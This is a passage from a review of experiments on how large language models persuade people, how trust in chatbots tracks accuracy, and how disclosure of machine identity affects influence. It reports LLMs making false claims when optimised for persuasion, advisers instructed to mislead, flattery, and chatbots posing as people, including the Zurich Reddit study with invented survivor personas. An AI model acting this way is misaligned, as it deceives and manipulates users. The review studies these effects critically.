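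Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) got a clearer result in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They paired participants with an LLM or a human persuader for a text conversation about policy, without telling them which it was. The human persuaders included ordinary people, top performers from an online persuasion tournament, professional fundraisers and 56 elite debaters. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid research time and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

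Ordinary people moved opinions by 4.7 points, the debaters by 8.3, and the LLMs by about 13, compared with a conversation about something non-political. The researchers then coached 43 of the debaters, who could study their old transcripts and see what the LLM would have written in their place. These debaters' average rose to 9.7 points, although the improvement could be due to chance.

The meta-analysis found no such advantage, probably because seven of its 12 comparisons used single messages and five used models from the GPT-3 family. People who write a single message in advance have time to improve it, so an LLM's speed gives it little advantage. In the live conversations, the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the LLMs produced 294 words in less than a second.

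The researchers then removed this advantage by making the LLMs write at roughly the same length and speed as the debaters. The LLMs' lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero, with a margin of error of less than 2 points.

### Why conversation persuades

A conversation can differ from a static message in at least four ways. People may receive more information, get answers to their own objections, pay attention for longer, and feel some relationship with whoever is replying.

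The slowed-down LLMs provide the best evidence that information matters, because their conversations had as many exchanges as before. The number of fact-checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and the LLMs moved opinions 4.2 points less. Participants' ratings of the arguments' strength and how much they had learned fell by about 12 points out of 100. Ratings of how well the partner understood them and their enjoyment of the conversation fell by only 6 or 7. But the researchers changed the length and speed of the replies together, and long, instant replies might also persuade because they leave people little time to think of counterarguments.

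In their other experiment, with 1,290 people, Costello and colleagues changed the content of the conversations directly. Conversations reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 10.9 points when the LLM could use facts, but by only 3.8 points when it had to persuade without evidence or reasoning. An LLM told to be brief used half as many words and made a third fewer claims, but persuaded people just as well.

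These findings are compatible if each extra claim adds less than the one before. In the contest with experts, cutting the claims by two-thirds reduced the effect by 4.2 points, or about 2.6 points for each halving. At that rate, cutting a third of the claims would reduce it by about 1.5 points, roughly the smallest reduction that Costello and colleagues' data can rule out.

Information therefore explains much of why some chatbots persuade better than others, but it may not fully explain why chat persuades better than text. In the 2025 political experiments, each additional claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion. At that rate, a 3-point gap would require ten extra claims, but the average conversation contained only 5.6. This calculation is rough because the average includes conversations with weaker models than the two that wrote the static messages, but it suggests that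 the conversations persuaded people through something besides added facts.

In *Games That Teach, Chats That Convince*, Alavi, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 43 people the same five facts about recycling or public transport as an essay, a chat or a text-based game. In the chat group, 79% said the topic had become more important to them, compared with 29% in the essay group. In both groups, 29% said they were more likely to act. Because each of these groups had only 14 people, and participants judged their own change of mind, the study is at most weak evidence that conversation adds something when the facts are the same.

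That extra effect may come from answers to people's own objections. Costello and colleagues' single message already addressed the reasons each person had given at the start, so the additional effect of conversation, about 3 points, must have come from later exchanges, if the gap is real. But those exchanges contained new facts as well as answers to new objections. A better design, which none of these experiments used, would show each person the replies a chatbot had given to a stranger with the same view. Readers would then get just as much information, but the replies would answer somebody else's objections.

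Hackenburg and colleagues tested personalisation in the 2025 study. They gave some of the models the participant's initial opinion and reasons, and in some versions also details such as age and party. This added only 0.43 points on average, and never more than one point. Answering objections may still be useful, because people reveal much of this information as they talk, and a model without a profile can respond to it.

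Longer attention is a less likely explanation. The average political conversation lasted nine minutes, while 200 words take about one minute to read. However, the slowed-down LLMs took about a minute and a half to send each reply, over just as many exchanges, and were less persuasive. People may have looked away while they waited. A static text that takes nine minutes to read would be a fairer comparison.

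A felt relationship is the explanation with the least support. When Costello and colleagues' LLM argued without facts, it told more stories and appealed more to empathy, but it was much less persuasive. Presenting the conversation as a debate did not detectably weaken the effect. In the contest with experts, the slowed-down LLMs seemed more human than the fast ones but persuaded people less. These were all short conversations between strangers, though, and people may feel differently about a chatbot they have confided in for months.

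People did not need to see the LLM as impartial to be persuaded by it. When Costello and colleagues told participants beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds, belief still fell by 9.1 points, compared with the usual 10.9. The difference could be due to chance, but the experiment was too small to detect a moderate loss of persuasive effect. This is some evidence against the prediction that recognising an attempt to persuade weakens it, but these participants learned only the AI's goal and did not have to spot a particular trick.

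People who trusted AI more were persuaded only a little more. Costello and colleagues combined three experiments with 2,594 people and found that each additional point on a seven-point scale of trust in AI was associated with about 2 more points of persuasion. People with fairly low trust still moved by almost 11 points. An LLM can evidently persuade people who do not particularly trust AI, perhaps because they judge its arguments separately from their source.

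### Information and psychological technique

Older persuasive technology often relied on psychological techniques, such as praise from a cartoon character on a CD-ROM. Alavi and colleagues say that classic systems for promoting sustainability raise awareness, personalise their advice and target specific behaviours.

In the 2025 political experiments, plain information worked better than several well-known techniques. Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned the models one of eight sets of instructions. Models told to focus on facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Moral reframing (connecting a position to the listener's own values) and deep canvassing (drawing out the listener's views before arguing) did significantly worse than the basic instruction to be persuasive. In Fogg's terms, these LLMs persuaded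 more as tools that supply information than as social actors.

The comparison does not show that the techniques are weak when people use them. Deep canvassing takes time and patience, and a model may do it badly in seven exchanges. Opinions about policy also differ from habits such as eating vegetables, where people often know what they should do but don't do it.

Evidence on actual behaviour is more mixed. In the last experiment of the contest with experts, Hackenburg and colleagues had an LLM and professional fundraisers ask people to give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The LLM, which was instructed to explain what a donation achieves, raised average donations by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for the fundraisers. But participants reported the largest differences on two older techniques, helping people plan how to act and building on small commitments. These impressions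 do not show which techniques the LLM used or which ones worked.

The effects did not last well. About four and a half months later, neither the LLM nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. In the political conversations, the LLMs' effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. It is therefore doubtful that a single conversation full of facts could replace a technology meant to change a habit.

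Persuasion with facts is also rational only if the facts are true. In the 2025 study, 81% of the LLMs' claims were accurate overall, but accuracy fell when the models were instructed to concentrate on supplying information. With those instructions, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, and 62% of its claims were accurate. Without them, it made fewer than 10 per conversation, and 78% were accurate.

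Optimising for persuasion also made models less accurate. The researchers trained a second model to predict which of a dozen possible replies would change a person's mind most, and used it to choose each reply. This made a group of open models 2.3 points more persuasive but lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. In the most persuasive combinations of model, instructions and training, almost 30% of claims were inaccurate.

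The false claims seem to have been a by-product of the success rather than its cause. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but did not persuade significantly more people. False claims still deceive anyone who believes them. A retailer that trained its chatbot only on completed sales could also end up with false claims without asking for them.

Participants were poor at noticing false claims. In the contest with experts, the share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with how strongly people felt that their partner had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were also as strongly associated as accurate ones with people's sense of having learned a lot. If Ana's chatbot gave her twenty facts about washing machines and six were wrong, she might well leave feeling better informed.

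## Experiments on whether trust follows accuracy

A person who has one conversation with a chatbot may never notice its false claims, but someone who uses it every week has more chances to learn how accurate it is. If trust adjusts to observed accuracy, as Lee and See's theory predicts, an inaccurate adviser should lose influence after a few mistakes. Researchers tested this idea on cockpit automation long before they tested it on chatbots.

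### Operators who can see the errors

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people fly a simulated aircraft on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. Participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine watched for malfunctions, and they had to notice any it missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant, either low or high, for some participants and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others.

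After about 20 minutes, people using an automated routine with constant reliability were substantially worse at noticing its failures than people using one whose reliability kept changing. When participants had nothing to do but monitor the system, they caught failures very efficiently, regardless of the routine's reliability. So they could spot the errors, but stopped looking for them when they were busy and the automation behaved predictably.

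Later studies also found that people adjust their trust, but imperfectly. In *How Can I Trust You?*, drivers trusted an automated car less and watched the road more closely immediately after it failed. Their trust recovered as the car worked properly again, but more slowly than it had fallen. In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, people received immediate feedback on how well they did with an automated aid. Their trust depended on the aid's initial reliability but did not follow later changes.

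### Five conversations with the same adviser

Chatbot users often have less information for judging reliability than these drivers and pilots. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran four preregistered experiments on whether people learn how reliable a chatbot is. Participants first answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, each with two possible answers. One question was whether a billiard ball is smoother than a scale model of the Earth of the same size. The questions were hard, and students in the first two experiments got only about half of them right.

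Participants then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers afterwards. The adviser was an LLM instructed to argue for a particular answer, whether or not it was right. Depending on the group, it argued for the right answer in all of the first four conversations, in two of them or in none. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, so the researchers could measure how much its earlier accuracy affected its influence.

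In the first experiment, 123 students learned the correct answer after every conversation. On the fifth question, which they had been unsure about, they adopted the adviser's answer 95% of the time if its four earlier answers had all been right, 80% if half had been right, and 61% if all had been wrong. The adviser's record mattered, but even the lowest rate was above the roughly 40% that the researchers expected from chance.

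The second experiment repeated this with 128 students who received no feedback. The three figures were 90%, 88% and 89%, so an adviser that had been wrong every time was about as convincing as one that had always been right.

These two experiments took place at different times, and nearly everyone in the second followed the adviser, so its record could make little difference. The third experiment dealt with both problems. Jones and colleagues randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or not. For the fifth conversation, they chose the question that each student had answered correctly with the most confidence. Their confidence in these answers averaged 95%. The adviser always argued for the wrong answer. Some students saw only a one-line hint instead of having a conversation. The hint stated the adviser's answer without reasons.

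| Format and earlier record | Gave in, with feedback | Gave in, without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, always right | 67% | 38% |
| Conversation, always wrong | 21% | 48% |
| Hint, always right | 25% | 19% |
| Hint, always wrong | 6% | 16% |

With feedback, students followed the adviser with the good record 46 points more often than the one with the bad record. Without feedback, they followed the consistently wrong adviser 48% of the time and the consistently right one 38% of the time. With about 50 students in each group, the margin of error on this 10-point difference is roughly 20 points, so the result doesn't show that people prefer bad advisers. It does rule out an advantage for the right adviser anywhere near 46 points when students had no feedback.

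These students had correctly learned that the adviser was reliable, and 67% of them then followed its advice and gave up a right answer they had been almost certain of. Feedback protects people from an adviser that is always wrong, but not from one that is usually right and occasionally misleads them. If the retailer's chatbot is accurate about dimensions, plugs and delivery times, Ana has good reason to believe it when it steers her towards the $900 machine.

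### Trust that starts high

Participants relied heavily on the LLM adviser from the beginning, although Jones and colleagues had expected them to be wary at first and to rely on it more as it proved itself. In the fourth experiment, where everyone received feedback, when the LLM disagreed with participants in the first conversation, they adopted its answer 83% of the time. After four correct answers, they did so 90% of the time, an increase that could be due to chance.

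Errors had a clearer effect. In the first experiment, success rates fell over the first four conversations, from 77% to 54% for the adviser that was right half the time and from 56% to 35% for the one that was always wrong. In the second experiment, without feedback, reliance showed no consistent change. A good record may still raise the LLM's success rate. In a fairer comparison, which the researchers made after seeing the data, the rate rose from 74% to 90%, but the increase was no longer significant with a different baseline.

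In the second experiment, people without feedback thought the always-right adviser made fewer mistakes than the others, rating the frequency of its errors at 3.0 out of 7, compared with 4.0 for the others. Yet they followed all three advisers equally often in the fifth conversation. Even students who had feedback, and who rated the always-wrong adviser's reliability at only 2.5 out of 7, followed it 61% of the time. People who distrust an adviser may still take its advice if they have no better idea of the answer.

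Students also could not tell why an adviser was wrong. The researchers had instructed it to mislead them, but students who had seen it fail four times thought honest error and instructions to mislead were almost equally likely. Ana would have the same difficulty if she found out that the chatbot had given her the wrong guarantee period.

Prior knowledge gave participants some protection against false claims. Across the four experiments, LLMs were about 17 points more successful with true claims than with false ones when participants were 90% sure of their own answer, but only about 1 point more successful when participants were 50% sure. This advantage for true claims appeared only in conversation, perhaps because asking questions gives people a chance to expose a weak argument. But 45% of the answers given with at least 90% confidence were wrong, so participants' confidence was a poor guide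 to whether they needed persuading.

### Hints, human advisers and flattery

In the third experiment, conversations persuaded students 42% of the time and hints 17%, averaged over all groups. The hints contained no reasons, so the comparison measures the combined effect of arguments and dialogue.

It also tests Gulati and Oliver's idea that fluent conversation keeps people from learning how reliable a chatbot is. On the main measure, the adviser's record had a similar effect in both formats once the researchers allowed for the lower success of hints. On a secondary measure, change in confidence, a good record added 37 points in conversation and 18 points with hints, but this difference was barely significant. So conversation made people rely on the adviser more, but did not detectably stop them from learning how reliable the adviser was when they had clear feedback.

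In the fourth experiment, the adviser was either OpenAI's GPT-5 or another participant. The 263 decision-makers were American adults, not students. Across all five conversations, they ended up agreeing with the LLM 83% of the time and with human advisers 65% of the time. These figures include conversations in which the adviser had agreed with them from the start. When the adviser disagreed with them in the first conversation, the LLM persuaded 83% of them and human advisers persuaded 50%.

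A good record also helped the LLM more than it helped human advisers. In the last conversation, an LLM that had always been right persuaded 90% of people, compared with 55% for one that had been right half the time. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance. Many human advisers did not understand the answers they were defending. As a group, they made false statements in 35% of the conversations in which they argued for the correct answer, compared with 5% for the LLM. An adviser who is right but explains the answer badly may get little credit for being right. The human advisers were ordinary people assigned a position to defend, so the result does not mean that Ana would trust a chatbot over an appliance engineer.

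Jones and colleagues also had an LLM classify the tactics in 3,563 conversations. Flattery in the adviser's opening message was associated with about 2.5 times the odds of success, equivalent to the difference between a 70% and an 85% chance of persuading someone. Restricting the analysis to opening messages makes it less likely that the adviser was simply complimenting people it had already persuaded. But the researchers did not assign the flattery at random, and in the earlier experiments that did assign praise, it rarely made people take more advice. GPT-5 was also highly persuasive while flattering people in only 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for the older GPT-4.5 on the same questions.

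These experiments have limits. Participants earned nothing for correct answers, and people might be more careful with their own money. Participants also had only five short conversations in one sitting, and the adviser always contradicted them at the end. All the participants who got no feedback were students, so it is uncertain whether older adults would also fail to learn without it.

### Why unchecked trust does not correct itself

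Suppose Ana is furnishing a kitchen and asks the retailer's chatbot ten questions in each conversation. It answers six correctly. If she found out whether each answer was correct, her trust would fall from 80 out of 100 towards 60, with each conversation closing half of the remaining gap, as in the earlier example.

But Ana can check little beyond a machine's measurements. Suppose she discovers one error in four and assumes the other answers are right. Nine of the ten answers then seem correct to her. If she updates her trust in the same way as before, it rises to 85 and then 87.5, although the chatbot is no more accurate.

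The accuracy a user perceives is 1 − d(1 − a), where a is the chatbot's real accuracy and d is the share of its errors that the user detects. If the user detects a quarter of the errors, a chatbot that is right 60% of the time seems 90% accurate, and one that is right 90% of the time seems 97.5% accurate. A real difference of 30 points then looks like 7.5. If the user detects no errors, every chatbot seems perfectly accurate.

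If Ana were more careful, she would disregard any answer she could not check. Her trust might then stay at 80, much as the students' reliance stayed level without feedback. Or she might base her trust only on the answers she could check, which would mislead her if the chatbot were good at questions about widths and bad at questions about noise. Nothing in any of these cases would bring her trust down towards 60, and further conversations would not help unless they gave her better evidence.

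Jones and colleagues give several reasons why feedback is scarce outside the laboratory. People mostly ask chatbots about things they do not know. The consequences of financial or dietary advice may take years to appear, and people may attribute them to something other than the advice. Some historical and personal questions never get a definite answer.

In some earlier experiments, people did learn without feedback how good an adviser was. The advice was numerical, such as a guess at the year of a historical event. Anyone who knows roughly when the United States was founded can see that an adviser who dates its constitution to 1450 is unreliable. A chatbot can give plausible reasons for an equally bad answer, which may be why the students failed to learn, although the experiments did not test this.

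### Long answers, sources and admitted doubt

People who cannot check an answer have to judge it by how it looks. Gulati and Oliver connect this to the halo effect, in which one good quality, such as fluency, makes people assume others, such as accuracy. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) describes users who rarely verify answers systematically and take a coherent, confident tone as a sign of competence.

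Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured whether trust follows accuracy in experiments with 301 people. Participants read a question with an LLM's answer and explanation, then estimated the probability that the answer was correct. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, which is the probability it had assigned to its own answer. Users do not normally see this number, although it can be a reasonable guide to whether the answer is right.

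When people read the models' usual explanations, they overestimated how often the answers were correct. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. They also distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well than the models' internal confidence did. Both the overestimation and this gap shrank when the wording matched the model's confidence, so that low-confidence answers began with an expression of doubt.

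Newer models have long overtaken the ones tested, which were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o. Steyvers and colleagues also deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence, and the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. Some of the overestimation may therefore have been a sensible guess by people who knew that LLMs usually do better. This does not explain the effect of length, which matters for Ana because a chatbot can easily write three paragraphs about a machine instead of one.

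*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) cites a study in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources and visible inconsistencies made them rely less on wrong ones. However, *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites evidence that citations can raise trust even when they barely support the claim. Whether a source helps or misleads people may depend on whether they open it.

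The effect of expressing doubt depends just as much on details such as wording. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) describes earlier work in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers more than the impersonal "there is an uncertainty, but...". In the paper's own experiment, 192 people answered eight difficult medical questions with help from prepared LLM answers, half of them wrong. One group saw no information about uncertainty. The others saw a single uncertainty score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or red shading on the individual words the model was unsure of.

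The shaded words made people agree with the LLM more often. Scores for the reasoning steps did not increase agreement, but people who saw them did less of their own checking, such as searching the web or opening links. They seem to have treated the scores as a substitute for checking. No format reliably made people's answers more accurate.

The three formats differed in the kind of display as well as the level of detail, and the shading came from a different calculation. Villavicencio and colleagues also kept scores that were too confident about wrong answers, because real systems produce them. The experiment therefore tests uncertainty displays as companies might build them today, and does not show what perfectly accurate ones would do. Steyvers and colleagues had better results with wording that varied with the model's confidence, but they measured only people's estimates of accuracy, not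 whether people checked the answers.

A general warning that AI can make mistakes doesn't help users identify which answers to check, because it applies to all of them. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) tested risk warnings in an experiment on health information. The warnings lowered every aspect of trust it measured, but participants remained equally confident in their decisions about whether to rely on the LLM. This doesn't prove that the warnings failed, since some participants may have been confident in a decision to be cautious.

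### Repairing trust after an error

A chatbot's manner may affect how people react when they discover an error. In *Building and Repairing Trust in Chatbots*, Mou, Ye and Ma (2026) had 132 students in Shanghai play seven rounds of an investment game with Tobi, a research assistant who posed as a chatbot and worked from a script. In each round, students decided how many of 100 virtual coins to invest on Tobi's advice, saw the result, and rated their trust from 0 to 10. By design, the investments lost money in the fourth and sixth rounds. Tobi was casual with half the students, calling them "friend", and deferential with the rest, calling them "master".

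Trust followed the results quickly. The average rating fell from 8.2 to 6.2 after the first loss and rose to 7.3 after the next gain. People's reliance again changed less than their stated trust, with investments falling from 76 coins to 71 in the round after the loss.

Students invested 76 coins with the friendly Tobi in the first round and 66 with the deferential one, which supports the prediction that social cues raise trust even when people think they are dealing with a machine. After the first loss, rated trust fell by 1.5 points for the friendly version and 2.6 for the deferential one. Mou and colleagues had expected trust in the friendly version to fall more, because a friend's failure might feel like a betrayal.

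According to the abstract, the friendly chatbot also helped repair trust, but the study's tests do not support this. Neither investments nor ratings recovered detectably faster with the friendly chatbot, and by the end the two groups' overall trust was almost equal. The study had no neutral version, so it is unclear whether students liked being called "friend" or disliked being called "master". A losing investment also does not necessarily mean the advice was bad, since good advice can fail through bad luck.

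### An agent that gives no advice

An agent can also keep people from relying on bad advice by not giving any advice. *Trust by Design* (Hassan, Aboromi and Unkelos-Shpigel, 2026) describes CASELy, an agent that helps students reflect on their social and emotional skills. Students write how they would react to a difficult situation at university and receive written feedback. The agent then asks one open question at a time, based only on what they have written, and refuses to recommend anything.

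The pilot had four participants, all software engineering students. Three used the system with the dialogue and one without it, each for about 15 minutes. On a user-experience questionnaire, the dialogue group scored 1.5 and the one control participant scored 0. In interviews, students liked that the agent left decisions to them.

Hassan and colleagues conclude that limiting what an agent does can produce appropriate reliance, but they measured experience and opinions, not reliance. Some of the interviews suggest the opposite. One student said the agent tells you that your thinking is correct whether or not it is. The researchers took this as a sign that the agent did not flatter people, but the student's description sounds more like indiscriminate approval. The same student's comment that the agent respected their decision fits the design better.

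A question-only agent would also be of limited use to Ana, who wants to know which machine is quieter. It wouldn't necessarily be neutral either, because a question like "How would you feel if the noise woke the baby every night?" could push her towards the $900 machine without recommending it.

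## Experiments on hiding or revealing that the speaker is a machine

In the investment game with Tobi, a person posed as a chatbot. Companies have more reason to do the reverse and let customers think a chatbot is a person. A web page could carry an invented testimonial or a photograph of a smiling adviser, but it could not answer questions, so few readers would have thought anyone was there. Suppose Ana's retailer names its chatbot Sophie, adds a pause before each reply, and never mentions that Sophie is software. Ana may well think she is chatting with an employee.

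CASA concerns people who know they are dealing with a machine and respond socially anyway, so it does not cover this case. If Ana thinks Sophie is human, her belief is false, and correcting it might change what she does.

### Sales calls, games and a charity appeal

Early evidence suggested that companies could lose many sales by telling customers they were talking to a machine. In *Machines vs. Humans* (2019), Luo and colleagues randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to receive a tightly structured sales call from a chatbot or a human worker. Some of the customers called by a chatbot were told so before the conversation, some were told later, and some were never told. Undisclosed chatbots sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. Disclosure before the conversation cut the purchase rate by about 80%.

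Customers who knew from the start that they were talking to a chatbot were curt and considered it less knowledgeable and less empathetic. Disclosure reduced sales less among customers who had used AI before, and less when it came late in the call. Luo and colleagues present late disclosure as a way to limit the lost sales, but it does so by letting customers believe for most of the call that they are talking to a person.

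Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019), in *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, separated the effect of a partner's behaviour from the effect of what people believed the partner to be. They had 698 people play at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with either a person or a learning algorithm. The researchers told about half of each group the truth about their partner and the rest the opposite.

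People cooperated slightly more with the algorithm (46%) than with human partners (41%). But they cooperated about ten percentage points less when they thought their partner was a bot, which cancelled the algorithm's advantage. The gap lasted for all 50 rounds, although players could see how their partner behaved. The researchers told another 190 people that they would do better if they treated the bot like a human, but this made no difference.

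Part of this gap may have come from the algorithm, which became less likely to attempt cooperation after repeated betrayals, so a little early prejudice could grow into a lasting difference. The players also exchanged no words, so the experiment shows a bias against machine partners but not how conversation affects it.

In *Effects of Persuasive Dialogues* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), a chatbot conversed with 790 people and asked them to give some of their $2 payment to the charity Save the Children. Each of its messages appeared after the name "Jessie" or "Jessie (bot)". The label had almost no effect on whether people thought Jessie was human. Of those who saw "(bot)" at least ten times, 36.1% still thought so, compared with 34.3% of those who saw only the name. Many of the chatbot's sentences came from people who had made the same appeal in an earlier study, so even the labelled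 version made some false claims about its own donation or family.

People who thought Jessie was human had about 55% higher odds of donating. This does not prove that the belief caused the donations, because Shi and colleagues randomly assigned only the labels. Someone who enjoyed the conversation might have been more likely both to donate and to think a person was typing. The researchers also analysed only the participants who believed the label they saw, and found fewer donations to "Jessie (bot)". That analysis has the same weakness, since it compares the two-thirds of the group shown the bot label who did not think Jessie was human with the third of the other group who did.

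### Whether people can tell

Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, measured whether people can tell a chatbot from a person, using a game that the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950. An interrogator exchanged text messages with a person and a machine at the same time, and after five minutes decided which was the person. Interrogators who were guessing would choose the machine half the time.

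In 1,023 games with 284 participants, interrogators chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it was told to act like an introverted young person who used slang, and 36% of the time without that instruction. They chose a version of ELIZA 23% of the time, in some cases because they did not expect an AI to be so rude. With another 205 people and 15-minute conversations, interrogators still chose the newer GPT-5 as the human in 59% of its games. Interrogators who knew more about LLMs or frequently used chatbots did no better than the others. The most accurate interrogators typed nonsense or told their partners to ignore all previous instructions, but few people tried this.

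Temtsin, Kaber and Proudfoot (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, had reached the opposite conclusion. They set no time limit, and only one participant mistook the LLM for the human. The different result may be due more to their use of the older GPT-4 than to the extra time, since tripling the length of the conversation did not help participants identify GPT-5.

Ana would be easier to fool than these interrogators, who knew that one of their two partners was a machine and could compare it with a real person. But LLMs pass as people mostly when somebody instructs them to act human, and a retailer's chatbot usually writes long, polished answers that can reveal what it is. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), British adults discussed policy with an LLM that was not made to seem human. Even without a label, at least 98% said afterwards that they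 had talked to an AI chatbot.

### The Reddit experiment

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran accounts on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to anyone who changes their mind. The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments, and nobody on the forum knew that LLMs had written them. In some comments the LLM posed as a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor or a Black man who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement. In one version of the experiment, another LLM first guessed the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts.

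The forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025, after the researchers told them about it. A draft paper reported that the LLM comments earned deltas three to six times as often as human comments. The researchers then decided not to publish, so the result never went through the checks a finished paper would have.

The design is also weak. The comparison group was the forum's other commenters, including some who had made little effort to persuade anyone, and the researchers did not randomly assign posts to human or LLM replies. Some of the LLM's evidence was invented personal experience, so the deltas may measure how well lies persuade. Most importantly, no account disclosed that a machine wrote its comments, so the experiment cannot show whether hiding this made them more persuasive.

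The moderators objected that forum members had not consented, that the rules prohibited undisclosed AI comments, and that posing as a survivor or a counsellor could harm people who had come for a sincere discussion. They also complained that the researchers had switched to personalised arguments without returning to the university's ethics committee. The researchers replied that they had read every comment before posting it and that disclosure would have made the study impossible. The university formally warned the lead researcher, and Reddit threatened legal action.

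The researchers' defence holds for a field experiment on strangers, but there are other ways to study false beliefs about who is speaking. Researchers can recruit people who agree to take part, mislead them about who wrote a message, and tell them the truth at the end.

### Whether an AI label makes arguments less persuasive

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) had 1,601 Americans each read a message by GPT-4o in favour of a little-discussed policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and named no author to the rest.

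The messages raised support for the policies by an average of 9.7 points out of 100. The effect with the AI label was within 0.1 points of the effect without a label, with a margin of error of about 2 points. The effect was 1 point smaller with the AI label than with the human label, a difference that could be due to chance. Almost 95% of those who saw the AI label believed it, so disbelief does not explain the result. Older participants, however, responded less well to messages with the AI label than to those with the human label.

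In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025), live conversation with an LLM reduced belief in conspiracy theories equally well whether participants thought they were talking to an AI or a person. In *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025), a bot added overlooked arguments to ten-minute group discussions about AI in healthcare. It broadened the discussions even when its name identified it as an AI.

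Telling people that a reply came from an AI can lower their trust without reducing the reply's influence. In one of their experiments on sycophancy, Cheng and colleagues told some of the 801 participants that a reply came from another person and the rest that it came from an AI. An AI wrote all the replies. On seven-point scales, participants rated the supposed human about 1.1 points higher for integrity and 0.6 points higher for ability. But the label did not significantly change how much the reply affected their view of who was right or their willingness to make amends.

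Labelling a chatbot as an AI may have a different effect in conversations about health. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, had people debate a COVID-19 conspiracy theory with an LLM. They expected the LLM to persuade better when labelled as an AI, because people might find a machine more neutral and worry less about losing face. Instead, belief fell by 7 points with the AI label and by about 13 points when participants thought they were debating a person, such as a journalist or a communication student. Participants also considered the supposed person more neutral.

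This result is less secure than it looks because Ballot and colleagues left out 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, roughly a third of those assigned to the human label. These people resembled the others in age, education and initial belief, but doubt develops during a conversation, and people who find the arguments unconvincing may be more likely to doubt that their partner is human. If the 87 had not changed their minds at all, the average fall for everyone assigned to the human label would have been about 9 points, not much more than the 7 with the AI label.

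Disclosing that a health message was written by AI could still plausibly make it less persuasive. The review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes studies by Ji and Zhang in which the label "AI-written" made corrections of health misinformation less persuasive, although strong arguments partly offset this effect.

### Whether disclosure costs less when bots seem competent

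Disclosing that the speaker was a machine removed most of the chatbot's effect in the sales calls but changed little in most of the later experiments on opinions. One explanation is that people in 2019 expected a bot to be incompetent and now expect it to know a great deal.

Luo and colleagues' results support this, since customers considered the disclosed chatbot less knowledgeable and those with experience of AI penalised it less. Xu, Dai and Yan (2026) found a much smaller negative effect in a later field experiment, *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*. A voice chatbot called 11,000 truck drivers for a Chinese freight platform, and disclosure at the start of the call reduced the response rate by about 11%. By contrast, *Do Consumers Respond Positively to ChatGPT Aided Ads* reports that consumers responded better to advertisements when they knew that ChatGPT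 had helped to write them.

But these studies differ in much more than the bot's reputation. Answering a call about freight is a smaller commitment than making a purchase, and an advertisement is not a conversation. The obvious test would be to repeat the 2019 sales calls with a modern LLM, which nobody has done. An even better test would have customers speak to either a clumsy or a capable chatbot, with and without disclosure. If disclosure reduces sales because customers think the bot is incompetent, it should reduce them less for the capable chatbot once customers have heard it answer a few questions.

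Competence cannot explain the results of the cooperation games, because players watched the algorithm for 50 rounds and still cooperated with it less when they thought it was a bot. People may simply feel less obliged to a machine. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) studied calls to borrowers who had missed a loan payment and found AI callers substantially less effective than human ones. A year later, borrowers whom an AI had called first had still repaid 1% less of the missed payment than those whom only humans had called. Choi and colleagues suggest that a promise made to an AI may feel less binding. But the AI may also have been worse at the job, since the study compared AI callers with human callers rather than varying only what borrowers were told about the caller.

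If obligation matters, disclosure should reduce persuasion most when a speaker asks for a favour, a promise or a purchase, and least when the speaker offers an argument that people can judge without considering who made it. Most of the results above fit this prediction, but not all. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* cites a meta-analysis of 121 experiments with 53,977 people, in which AI and human communicators had similar effects on attitudes and behaviour. The AI communicators were less effective only at changing what people intended to do.

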